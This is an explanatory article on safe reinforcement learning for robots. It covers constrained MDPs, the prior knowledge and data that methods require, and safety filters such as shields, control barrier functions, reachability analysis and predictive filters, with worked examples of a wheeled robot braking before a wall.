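# Safe reinforcement learning: which methods need a known safety function, and how the need for data limits their use on real robots

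## What safe reinforcement learning is and what a method may know in advance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings and picks an *action*. The surroundings then change to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*, which is higher the better it is doing. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. The agent's *policy* is a rule that takes a state and returns an action, or a probability for each action. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a stopping point. Over many episodes, the agent adjusts its policy to collect more reward.

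Suppose a small wheeled robot has to cross a room with a wall along one side. Its state is its position, heading and speed, its actions are commands to the two wheels, and its reward at each step is its progress towards the far door. Nothing in this setup prevents the robot from hitting the wall. An untrained agent picks its actions roughly at random, and it learns to avoid the wall by driving into it.

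*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected reward in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". A later definition, in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), requires the constraints to hold during both training and deployment, which excludes many methods that meet the older definition.

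### Rewards, costs and the safety budget

The usual formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which the field credits to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A Markov decision process is the bundle of states, actions, dynamics and reward just described, with the proviso that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a *cost signal* $c(s,a)$, a number that the agent receives at each step and that is high when the step was unsafe, and a *safety budget* $d$, which limits the total:

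$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later steps count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over all the runs the policy might produce. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) still states the problem in this form.

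If a single number combined reward and cost, somebody would have to decide how much progress across the room a collision cancels out, and if that penalty were too small, the best policy would scrape along the wall. Wendl and colleagues argue that keeping the two separate stops agents from earning high reward through harmful behaviour. Many algorithms still combine them internally, however. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the CMDP is popular because expected reward and expected cost have the same mathematical structure and can be added together. Lagrangian methods can therefore train an ordinary agent on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and adjust the multiplier $\lambda$ until the total cost falls to the budget.

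### What the designer supplies

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, define the problem using three functions: the dynamics, the task objective and the safety constraints. They split each into a part the designer knows beforehand and a part the agent has to learn from data. For the wheeled robot, the known part of the dynamics might be the textbook relation between wheel speeds and motion, and the unknown part might be how much the wheels slip on a patch of carpet.

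The method also needs a safe start. This can be a single state where the robot can wait without harm, a larger set of such states, or a *fallback policy*, which is a complete, cautious policy the agent can switch to when its own action might be unsafe.

Methods differ in which of the four they assume. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, gave their agent the exact dynamics and an initial set of safe states, and had it learn which other states were safe. Wendl and colleagues treat the dynamics as uncertain, but assume a known cost function and a cautious policy already obtained from a simulator or old data. Both methods can fairly be described as safe exploration of an unknown environment, although different parts of the environment are unknown in each.

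A *safety function* assigns a number $g(s,a)$ to taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the pair counts as safe when that number is zero or more. For the robot, $g$ is the clearance from the wall after the action, minus a margin of 10 cm.

The safety function is *known* if the agent can compute it before acting. A robot with a map of the room and a good estimate of its position can compute $g$ for each wheel command it is considering and discard those for which $g$ is negative. García and Fernández describe an early method of this kind, by Geramifard and colleagues, which assumed the agent was given a function that classifies each action in each state as safe or catastrophic. García and Fernández list two drawbacks: someone has to model the constraint correctly, and the method assumes the dynamics are at least partly known.

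The safety function $g$ is *measured* if the agent learns its value at a state only after visiting that state. For example, a robot with no map and only a short-range sensor that reads the clearance where it is standing must go to a new spot to learn $g$ there. Similarly, the agent of Turchetta and colleagues explored digital terrain models as a rover would and received noisy measurements of the safety feature only at the places it visited.

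It is *inferred* if the agent learns it from people's labels, demonstrations or preferences. Suppose the wall is freshly painted and the owner dislikes seeing the robot pass close to it. No sensor can measure that dislike, but the owner can press a button whenever the robot comes too near, and the agent then has to work out from the button presses where "too near" begins. In an experiment by Vidal and colleagues that García and Fernández report, a person punished a robot by pressing a button on a wireless joystick, took over the controls, drove the robot to a suitable place, and pressed a second button to let it go on learning.

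Simulators blur these categories because the agent in a typical benchmark receives a cost after each step but has no access to the formula behind it. The literature therefore calls the constraint unknown and the cost observed, even though a person wrote the formula. Wachi and colleagues divide the work into problem formulation, where the researcher fixes the cost function and its threshold, and then policy optimisation. The simulator's code computes the cost from the exact position of every object. On a physical robot, the same code needs a sensor to measure each quantity it uses, and for some quantities no sensor exists. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in the real world one observes whether a catastrophe occurred, but never how probable it was. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) add in *Challenges of Real-World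 Reinforcement Learning* that operators of real systems often take their safety constraints for granted and never write them down. A simulated result with an "unknown" constraint is therefore evidence that an agent can manage without the formula, but it doesn't show how a real robot would obtain the cost.

Even an agent that knows $g$ exactly may not know whether it can stay safe. Suppose the robot is half a metre from the wall and driving straight at it at 2 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 2 m/s every second. It needs a full metre to stop, so a collision is already certain, even though $g$ will still be about 0.3 m after the next control step (one cycle of observing and acting, here a twentieth of a second). *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the states that are safe now from those that stay safe under the policy. It notes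 that a model-free agent, which learns without a model of the dynamics, knows neither the dynamics nor the boundary of this second set in advance. To anticipate that boundary, an agent needs both the safety function and the dynamics, or else a cautious policy that has been shown to stay inside it.

### How strict the limit is, and when it holds

Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety. In terms of $g$ and $c$ they come to this:

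| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| III, hard | $g(s_t,a_t)\ge 0$ at every step $t$ |
| II, probabilistic | $\Pr\big(g(s_t,a_t)\ge 0\big)\ge p$ at every step $t$ |
| I, encouraged | $g(s_t,a_t)\ge -\epsilon$, with a penalty that grows with $\epsilon$; or $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\big]\le d$ |

The probabilistic level gives only a weak guarantee over a long run when $p$ applies to each step separately. If every step is safe with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, a run of 200 steps is safe throughout with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. At 20 steps a second, that run lasts ten seconds. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) gives a stricter version, which requires the whole run to stay inside the safe states with probability at least $1-\delta$. It also points out that the CMDP's limit on expected cost is weaker than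 hard safety at every step.

A limit on expected cost is weaker than a limit on every run because it can allow rare but severe failures. Suppose a robot's cost is 1 for every step in which it touches the wall and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and the limit on expected total cost is $d=5$. One policy drives close to the wall because that is the quickest way across. With probability 0.9, the robot avoids contact and the total cost is 0. With probability 0.1, a wheel slips and the robot grinds along the wall for 40 steps, at a cost of 40. The expected cost is $0.9\times 0+0.1\times 40=4$, so the policy satisfies the limit, even though one run in ten has eight times the allowed cost and may break the robot. A policy that brushes the wall for exactly six steps in every run has an expected cost of 6 and violates the limit.

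An expected-cost limit can protect a single run if the budget is small enough. Wachi and colleagues use a standard probability inequality to show that the chance of entering an unsafe state at any time in a run is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. With a budget of 0.01 instead of 5, the chance of any contact during a run is therefore at most 1%. Checking that a policy meets this limit is difficult, because a policy that fails once in a hundred runs still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs in a row without a failure. A stricter formulation requires total cost to stay under $d$ with probability 1, which would rule out the wall-hugging policy above. Wachi and colleagues warn that such strict formulations usually lower the reward.

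At any of these levels, a guarantee can cover all of training or, more weakly, only the finished policy. A *training-time guarantee* is a proof that the limit holds while the agent is still learning. Wendl and colleagues require $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$ for every episode $n$, where $\pi_n$ is the policy that the agent uses in that episode and $J_c(\pi_n)$ is its expected total cost. They reason that poor performance during learning is tolerable but harm is not.

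Lagrangian methods, also called primal-dual methods, can produce a policy that is safe after training without being safe during it. The multiplier on the cost typically rises after the agent has exceeded its cost limit, so the algorithm learns from its violations. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that such algorithms do not guarantee that the constraints hold during training. It also describes an earlier method whose exact update required too much computation, and whose practical version used approximations and might violate the constraints during training. Safety after training may be enough for a robot that is trained in simulation before it is switched on, but a robot that learns while operating in the real world needs safety during training.

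Wachi and colleagues sort about fifty methods by whether safety holds during training, after convergence, or both. Offline methods, which learn from a fixed, previously collected dataset, count as safe during training because the agent takes no actions while it learns. Several of them offer no safety guarantee for the resulting policy.

When a guarantee applies and how strict it is are separate matters, and a guarantee can be strong in only one of them. The theorem of Wendl and colleagues covers every episode with high probability, but it limits only the expected cost in each episode. That limit alone does not rule out an unlucky run like the 40 steps along the wall, even in the first episode.

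### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

An agent that starts with no prior knowledge cannot prove that any first action is safe. Suppose a robot has no map, no model and no known safe starting state, and it considers driving forward. The floor ahead might be clear, or there might be a staircase. The robot has no observations to rule out either possibility, so a proof that driving forward is safe would have to hold in both cases, and it fails if there is a staircase. The same argument applies to every other action, including standing still, since the robot might be on a slope without brakes.

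Several papers argue that safe exploration requires some prior knowledge of what is safe. García and Fernández argue that an agent exploring at random would have to visit an undesirable state before it could label the state undesirable, which is too late if the agent cannot get back. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration hopeless unless the agent starts in a safe place. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) makes a similar argument about Gaussian processes, which model an unknown function by giving a prediction and an error band at every point. If the designer starts the model with the same neutral prediction everywhere, it has too little information to identify any point as safe with high probability. The method therefore begins from a "seed" of decisions that somebody has declared safe.

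How hard this requirement is to meet depends on the robot. Turchetta and colleagues note that a single state is enough as a seed if some action leads straight back to it. A parked robot on a level floor meets this condition, but a drone in mid-air does not.

A safe start is still not enough, because if safety could change arbitrarily from one spot to the next, knowing that one spot is safe would reveal nothing about the spots around it. Turchetta and colleagues therefore assume that $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so a safe reading at one spot can show that nearby spots are safe too. When $g$ is the clearance from a wall, $L$ is 1, because a robot that moves one metre cannot get more than one metre closer. A reading of $g=0.5$ m then shows that every spot within half a metre is safe. No such argument gives $L$ for the grip of an unfamiliar floor, so somebody has to choose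 it. If the chosen value is too small, the safety proof is false, and if it is too large, the robot can advance only in very small steps. Wendl and colleagues likewise assume known bounds on how sharply the dynamics, reward and cost can change. Such assumptions are prior knowledge as much as a map is, though they are easy to overlook.

Perhaps the most serious attempt to do without the designer's knowledge lets the agent ask a mentor what to do. Plaut and colleagues, who propose this, agree that learning by trying actions directly is hopeless when mistakes are irreparable. They contrast their approach with two CMDP methods that guarantee the agent will satisfy constraints it does not know at first, but that assume a strictly safe policy from the outset, periodic resets, and costs the agent can observe. They show that, even with a mentor, an algorithm in general either keeps asking all the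 time or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic, they show that the rate of asking and the added risk compared with the mentor's own both shrink towards zero over time.

Plaut and colleagues' agent knows nothing about the environment in advance, but its algorithm must be given a class of policies that includes the mentor's, so their description of it as having no prior knowledge is only partly true. The proof also assumes that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. This is another form of the smoothness assumption, though the agent need not know the constant. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the idea to agents that must also earn reward. These agents follow a standard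 algorithm most of the time and ask for help in unfamiliar situations. In this approach, the knowledge comes from a person who must be available whenever the agent asks.

### Sample efficiency, and why a robot's data are expensive

What the designer cannot supply, the agent has to learn from experience. *Sample efficiency* is how few interactions with the environment a method needs to reach a given performance. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues express it as

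$$\min |D| \quad\text{such that}\quad R(\mathrm{Train}(D)) > R_{\min},$$

that is, the size of the smallest data set $D$ from which training produces a policy whose reward $R$ exceeds a chosen threshold. The threshold matters. A method can look frugal because its authors asked little of it.

In simulation, a laboratory can get more data by buying more computing, since it can run thousands of copies of a simulated robot in parallel, each faster than real time. A physical robot that runs at 20 Hz produces 20 control steps a second, however many computers are available. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that there is often only one instance of a real system to learn on, and they describe most such systems as slow, fragile or expensive enough that every piece of data is costly.

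The robot also changes while it learns. Its motors and joints wear, usually without a sensor to record it, so data from the first week come from a slightly different machine than the one running in the tenth. CMDP methods also commonly assume that the agent returns to a fresh starting state after each episode. A simulator does this by overwriting a few variables, but someone has to carry a real robot back unless its designers have given it a way to return by itself.

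Caution makes the shortage of data worse. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that an agent that must always act safely can explore only a little, so its data cover a small part of the possible states, and that safety violations are very rare in the logs of real systems. A robot that keeps well away from a wall gathers almost no evidence about where the danger begins, and an agent with a measured or inferred safety function has to find this out.

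García and Fernández note that a teacher who guides an agent towards promising states reduces the number of samples it needs, as well as helping to keep it safe. But they doubt whether constant monitoring is practical, because of the time it takes from people. On a robot, each hour of monitored learning requires an hour of someone's time.

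## Proofs that need a known safety function and a model

If a designer can write down both the safety function and a model of the dynamics, the robot needs much less data to stay safe. Four families of methods use this knowledge to guarantee safety during training. Each puts a *safety filter* between the agent and the motors, which checks every action the agent proposes and changes the unsafe ones. The agent can then learn with almost any ordinary algorithm.

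*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives the proof in its general form. The proof requires a set of states that all respect the safety limits. From each state, at least one action must be certain to lead to a state in the set. Engineers call such a set *control invariant*, and finding one is the difficult part. If the robot starts inside the set and takes only actions that keep it there, each action leads to a state with another permitted action, so the robot can stay within the safety limits for as long as it runs.

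### A robot that must be able to stop

Suppose the wheeled robot is 1.2 m from the wall and driving straight at it at 2 m/s. It can brake or accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and its control step is 0.1 s. At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop, so, ignoring the 10 cm margin, the safe set contains every state with distance $d\ge v^2/4$. At 2 m/s the robot needs 1 m, which leaves 20 cm to spare.

The agent proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². During the step the robot would cover 0.205 m and reach 2.1 m/s, which leaves 0.995 m where it would need 1.10 m. The filter blocks the action, although the robot would still be almost a metre from the wall. For an acceleration $a$ in general, the test is

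$$1.0-0.005\,a\;\ge\;\frac{(2+0.1\,a)^2}{4},$$

and within the robot's range it holds for every $a\le 0$ and for no positive $a$. A filter that picks the nearest permitted action therefore sets the acceleration to zero. This passes exactly: the robot ends the step with 1.0 m left and needs 1.0 m. It is now on the edge of the safe set, and at the next step the only permitted action is full braking.

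School-level physics is enough to calculate this robot's safe set. When the physics is harder, the four constructions are ways to find a safe set or to manage without a complete one.

### Shields computed from a specification

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) finds the set by solving a game. Its worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second and, when the valve is open, in at 1 to 2 litres a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent has to save energy without knowing how energy use depends on the water level. The construction has four steps.

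1. The designer writes the rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always" and "at the next step". An algorithm translates them into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads events one at a time and enters an error state when a rule fails.
2. The designer supplies a second automaton, the *abstraction*, which describes coarsely how the tank can behave. It needs no probabilities, but it must allow everything that the real tank might do.
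3. The algorithm combines the two into a game, which has 602 states for the tank. The environment picks the next observation and the controller picks the action. The *winning region* $W$ contains the game states from which the controller can avoid the error state whatever the environment does.
4. In game state $q$, after observation $l$, the shield permits the actions

$$\{a : \delta(q,l,a)\in W\},$$

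where $\delta$ is the rule that gives the next game state.

The finished shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and in that time up to 6 litres can flow in while nothing flows out.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that with such a shield, every run obeys the specification during and after learning, provided the environment stays within the abstraction. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far could break a rule after that action, whatever the agent did next. Their algorithm computed each of the shields for the tank, two small grid worlds and a simulated car in two seconds or less. The car learned faster with its shield and never hit a wall, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of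 training.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* reduces the safe set to a single number $h(s)$, which is zero or more inside the set and negative outside it. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, require that at every state in the set some action satisfies

$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0\le\eta\le1.$$

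If the robot always takes such an action, $h(s_t)$ is at least $(1-\eta)^t h(s_0)$, which never falls below zero. The constant $\eta$ controls how quickly $h$ may decrease. For the wheeled robot, $h=d-v^2/4$ starts at 0.2. With $\eta=1$, $h$ may fall to zero in one step, which gives the limit of zero acceleration found above. With $\eta=0.5$, $h$ must still be at least 0.1 after one step, so the robot has to start braking at once, at about 0.98 m/s².

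Cheng and colleagues do not assume an exact model. They write the dynamics as

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t)+B(s_t)\,a_t+d(s_t),$$

where $f$ and $B$ form a known but possibly poor model, for instance one that ignores friction, and $d$ is now the unknown remainder rather than a distance. After each step, the gap between the predicted and the actual next state gives one measurement of $d$. A Gaussian process turns these measurements into an estimate $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The filter then looks for the smallest correction $u$ to the agent's action $a$. For barriers of the form $h(s)=p^{\top}s+q$, it solves

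$$\min_{u,\,\epsilon}\ \|u\|+K\epsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad p^{\top}\big[f+B(a+u)+\mu\big]-k\,|p|^{\top}\sigma+q\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)-\epsilon,$$

together with the limits of the motors. The term with $k$ subtracts a safety allowance for what the Gaussian process does not yet know. The slack $\epsilon$ lets the filter return an action even when none satisfies the condition, and a huge $K$, such as $10^{12}$, makes it a last resort.

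If the filter never needs slack anywhere in the set, the theorem guarantees that the robot stays inside with probability $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ depends on $k$. If the slack is at most $\epsilon_{\max}$, the guarantee applies to the slightly larger set $h\ge-\epsilon_{\max}/\eta$. With a slack of 1 cm and $\eta=0.5$, the robot could go 2 cm past its limit. Cheng and colleagues give $k=2$ for 95% confidence, but that is the confidence at one state, so a 95% guarantee for a whole run requires a larger $k$.

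Restricting barriers to straight lines also makes the robot keep more clearance than it needs, because the braking curve is not straight. For the wheeled robot, the straight-line rule $d\ge v$ works at speeds up to 2 m/s, but it requires 2 m of clearance at full speed, where 1 m is enough.

The method needs little data to keep the agent safe because the Gaussian process learns only the error in an existing model. Cheng and colleagues fitted it to the latest batch of about 1,000 points, which a robot running at 20 Hz would collect in 50 seconds. They report that in simulated pendulum and car-following tasks, the agent stayed safe throughout and needed far fewer samples to learn than standard algorithms did.

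### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Instead of asking the designer for $h$, reachability analysis computes the safe set from the model. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, start from a function $l(x)$ that is zero or more wherever the robot is allowed to be, and a model $\dot x=f(x,u,d)$, in which $u$ is the control and $d$ a disturbance that stands for everything the model leaves out. The designer, or a Gaussian process, bounds the disturbance at each state by a set $\hat{\mathcal D}(x)$. The analysis then treats the disturbance as an opponent that tries to push the robot out of the allowed region. In simplified notation, the value of this game is

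$$V(x)=\max_{u}\ \min_{d\in\hat{\mathcal D}}\ \min_{t\ge0}\ l(x_t),$$

the closest the robot ever comes to breaking its limits when both sides play as well as they can. The safe set is where $V(x)\ge0$. With no disturbance and with $l$ as the distance to the wall, $V$ for the wheeled robot is $d-v^2/4$ again, so the analysis would have produced the barrier function by itself. If a slope might push the robot towards the wall at up to 0.5 m/s², its brakes are worth only 1.5 m/s² in the worst case. The required distance rises to $v^2/3$, or 1.33 m at 2 m/s, and the robot at 1.2 m is already outside the safe set.

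The agent can take any action inside the set, but at the boundary the filter imposes the action that is optimal in the game. Safety is guaranteed as long as the true disturbance stays within its bound. If the bound comes from a Gaussian process, the guarantee is probabilistic.

Fisac and colleagues tested this on a physical four-rotor drone that learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground. Although their safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass, the drone learned a suitable controller without crashing, even from an uninformative starting policy.

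### Predictive safety filters

A fourth approach avoids computing the whole safe set. At each step, a *predictive safety filter* searches for a plan that begins with something close to the agent's action and ends somewhere harmless. Krasowski and colleagues state the version that Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger developed as

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{L-1}}\ \mathrm{dist}(a,a_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1}=F(s_i,a_i),\quad s_i\in S_{\text{safe}},\quad s_L\in M.$$

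Here $a$ is the agent's proposal, $F$ the model, $S_{\text{safe}}$ the states within the limits, and $L$ the number of steps in the plan. The terminal set $M$ is a small control-invariant set with a known controller that keeps the robot in it. The robot carries out only $a_0$ and plans again at the next step. If the search fails, it follows the rest of its last successful plan until it reaches $M$ or the search succeeds again.

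For the wheeled robot, $M$ can be every stationary state that is clear of the wall. From 2 m/s, full braking takes ten steps. An eleven-step plan can therefore begin with one step at constant speed, so the filter allows zero acceleration, as before. A ten-step plan would have to start full braking immediately, although the robot has 20 cm to spare. A short horizon is safe but makes the filter more cautious than necessary, while a long one requires solving a larger optimisation problem every tenth of a second.

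An exact model allows a hard safety guarantee, and robust versions of the method extend it to bounded disturbances. But Krasowski and colleagues point out that Wabersich and Zeilinger model the dynamics with a Gaussian process, which rules out a hard guarantee.

The inputs and guarantees of the four constructions are as follows.

| Construction | What the designer supplies | What the proof gives |
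|---|---|---|
| Shield | Rules in temporal logic; an abstraction that covers all real behaviour | No violation while the abstraction holds |
| Control barrier function | $h$; a rough model; motor limits; assumptions about the model's error | The robot stays in the set with probability $1-\delta$, if no slack is needed |
| Reachability | The allowed region; a model; a bound on the disturbance | No violation while the disturbance stays within its bound |
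| Predictive filter | State and action limits; a model; a terminal set with its controller | No violation if the model is exact, or within stated error bounds in robust versions |

All of them also require a safe starting state and sufficiently accurate state measurements. None requires knowing the reward in advance. Constraint-manifold methods, which later researchers ran on a robot arm, also require known constraints.

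### Replace, project or mask

A filter that can tell safe actions from unsafe ones also needs a rule for handling the unsafe ones. Krasowski and colleagues classify methods by this rule. They write $\varphi(s,a)=1$ when the filter has verified action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varphi(s,a)=0$ otherwise.

*Replacement* executes the agent's action if $\varphi=1$ and otherwise substitutes another verified action $\psi(s)$, which may be a random safe one or the output of a cautious controller. *Projection* executes the nearest verified action, $\arg\min_{\hat a}\mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a)$ subject to $\varphi(s,\hat a)=1$. *Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. For a finite list of actions, it rescales the agent's probabilities:

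$$\pi_m(a|s)=\varphi(s,a)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\sum_{a'}\varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a'|s)}.$$

When the wheeled robot proposes its acceleration of 1 m/s², projection changes it to zero. Replacement might substitute full braking or any other value from −2 to 0, and masking would have let the agent choose only from that range. Masking is harder with continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues devised a simple version that shrinks the action range around its midpoint. The robot's range runs from −2 to 2, so the midpoint is zero, and no wider interval centred on zero fits between −2 and 0. This mask would therefore leave the agent only one action, zero acceleration.

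Krasowski and colleagues compared the three in simulation, on an inverted pendulum and on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. All the filters used the same safe set. They trained five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, and each run on the quadrotor lasted 200,000 steps. One such run would take almost three hours on a physical robot at 20 Hz.

No filtered agent violated the limits, but the unfiltered agents exceeded them during training and even after their performance had levelled off. The fully trained quadrotor policies from four of the five algorithms had these averages over 30 episodes. A reward closer to zero is better, and the intervention rate is the share of steps at which the filter changed the action.

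| Algorithm | No filter: reward | No filter: violation rate | Replacement: reward | Replacement: intervention rate | Projection: reward | Projection: intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | 0.94 | −0.39 | 0.23 | −0.31 | 0.47 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.02 | −0.34 | 0.46 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | 0.95 | −0.19 | 0.12 | −0.25 | 0.26 |
| SAC | −0.88 | 0.96 | −0.15 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.52 |

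The replacement columns are for random safe actions. Masking earned −0.43, −0.25 and −0.16 with continuous PPO, discrete PPO and TD3.

Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement performed best on average, and they would not recommend projection to someone starting afresh, partly because small numerical errors can make its optimisation problem unsolvable. The ranking is not very firm, since projection beat replacement with continuous PPO, masking beat both with TD3, and unfiltered discrete PPO ended up safe with the best reward of its group. The zero violations are also limited evidence of safety, because the simulated disturbances came from the same range that the filters assumed. The benchmark therefore measures how much a filter reduces reward when its model is right.

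### Who supplies the safe set and the bound

Krasowski and colleagues concede that barrier functions are hard to find, particularly when obstacles move. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys ways to learn them instead, including from expert demonstrations and by supervised machine learning. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) extends the idea to controllers without a model. Learning a barrier function spares the designer from deriving one, but does not by itself supply the proof. The theorem requires the barrier condition to hold everywhere in the set, and a neural network can satisfy it at every state in its training data but fail at a state in between. Somebody still has to verify the network, or bound how much its output can change between samples.

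The bound on the disturbance is harder to supply, because it describes what the designer doesn't know. Fisac and colleagues note that a loose bound shrinks the safe set and leaves the agent little room to learn, while a tight one may fail to cover what the real robot does. Krasowski and colleagues suggest conformance checking, which tests whether the model and its disturbance term can reproduce recorded behaviour of the real system. This can expose a bound that is too tight, but only if the recordings include behaviour that exceeds it.

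Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn the bound from data and carry the statistical error through to the guarantee. The designer still supplies the safety rules. For each action in each state, sampled transitions give a set of possible probabilities for the next state, which contains the true ones with high confidence. The shield first computes an upper bound $\beta(s)$ on the chance of breaking the rules from state $s$, assuming the best actions and the worst probabilities in each set:

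$$\beta(s)\ \ge\ \min_a\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \mathbb E_{s'\sim\mu}\big[\beta(s')\big],\qquad \beta=1\ \text{at a violation}.$$

It then gives the agent an allowance, which is the highest probability of a violation permitted over the rest of the episode. The agent may choose any mixture of actions whose worst-case expected allowance at the next step does not exceed the current allowance.

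Suppose the allowed risk of a violation is 5%, and a shortcut can lead the robot onto a slippery patch, from which the risk is 20%. If the data show only that the robot ends up on the patch at most 30% of the time, the worst-case risk of the shortcut is 6%. The shield therefore lets the agent take the shortcut at most five times in six, and a risk-free route otherwise. If more data lower the 30% bound to 25%, the worst-case risk falls to 5% and the agent may take the shortcut every time.

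Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield permits is safe for all the probabilities in the sets, and that the shield permits every policy with that property. The safety limit applies to the whole run, which avoids the weakness of per-step probabilities. In their experiments, the agents recovered strong rewards as the number of samples grew. With shields built on single best estimates of the probabilities, agents could break the safety limit.

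Building the shield requires data. If the true chance of reaching the slippery patch is 0.2, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 150 trials are needed to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.3, and about 600 to show that it is below 0.25. These numbers are for one action in one state. The data must also be collected before the shield is built, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that they come from earlier runs or a simulator. Earlier runs on a robot need some other protection, and data from a simulator are informative about the robot only as far as the simulator matches it.

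### Computation that grows with dimension

Reachability analysis in its basic form computes $V$ on a grid. With 100 grid points for each state variable, the grid has 10,000 points for the wheeled robot's two variables, 100 million for four variables, and a trillion for the benchmark quadrotor's six. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four variables. Shields have a similar problem, because the effort of building the automaton grows exponentially with the number of discrete states. Finding a barrier function can also take exponential effort.

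Later methods give up some precision for speed. Set-based reachability tracks simple shapes, such as boxes and their generalisations, instead of grid points. For most shapes, the computation it needs grows only polynomially with the number of variables. A method of this kind produced the safe set for the benchmark quadrotor, though one conversion step needed too much computation for much larger systems. Kochdumper and colleagues used set-based analysis to filter the actions of a physical F1TENTH car, a small racing car for research.

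A simpler model can also help. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that a shield has to represent only the parts of the world that matter for the safety rules, and Fisac and colleagues flew their drone on the point-mass model. However, the details that such a model omits become part of the disturbance, which then needs a wider bound, and this shrinks the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 studies with hard guarantees up to about 2023, only a handful of which included physical experiments, and they name efficiency as one of the main things that must improve.

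### Filters that distort learning

A filter also changes the experience the agent learns from. Suppose the agent proposes to accelerate, the filter brakes instead, and the robot earns a good reward. If the agent credits the reward to accelerating, it learns to keep proposing unsafe actions. If it credits braking, it learns from an action that its policy did not choose, which violates an assumption of algorithms such as PPO. In the benchmark, continuous PPO with replacement did worse when it learned from the executed action. After training, the filter intervened at 86% of steps, compared with 23% when the agent learned from its own proposal.

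Subtracting a small penalty from the reward at each intervention was the best remedy on average. It cut the intervention rate of discrete PPO with projection from 0.46 to 0.02 and improved the reward from −0.34 to −0.24, but it made almost no difference for TD3 with replacement. For shields, Alshiekh and colleagues show that the environment and the shield together form an ordinary Markov decision process, as long as the agent can observe the shield's state and the shield substitutes actions by a fixed rule. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes therefore also converges with such a shield. The trained agent may still propose unsafe actions, so a shield that corrects actions has to stay in place after training.

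Projection also pushes actions to the edge of what is safe. With the wheeled robot, one projected step left full braking as the only safe choice. An agent that proposes several unsafe actions in a row soon has almost no safe actions left to explore.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose the wheeled robot's brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of 2, perhaps because the floor is dusty. The filter lets the robot drive at 2 m/s until it is 1 m from the wall, then applies full braking. The robot now needs 1.33 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 1 m/s, even though every action passed the filter. The theorem is still true, but its guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes the brakes deliver 2 m/s².

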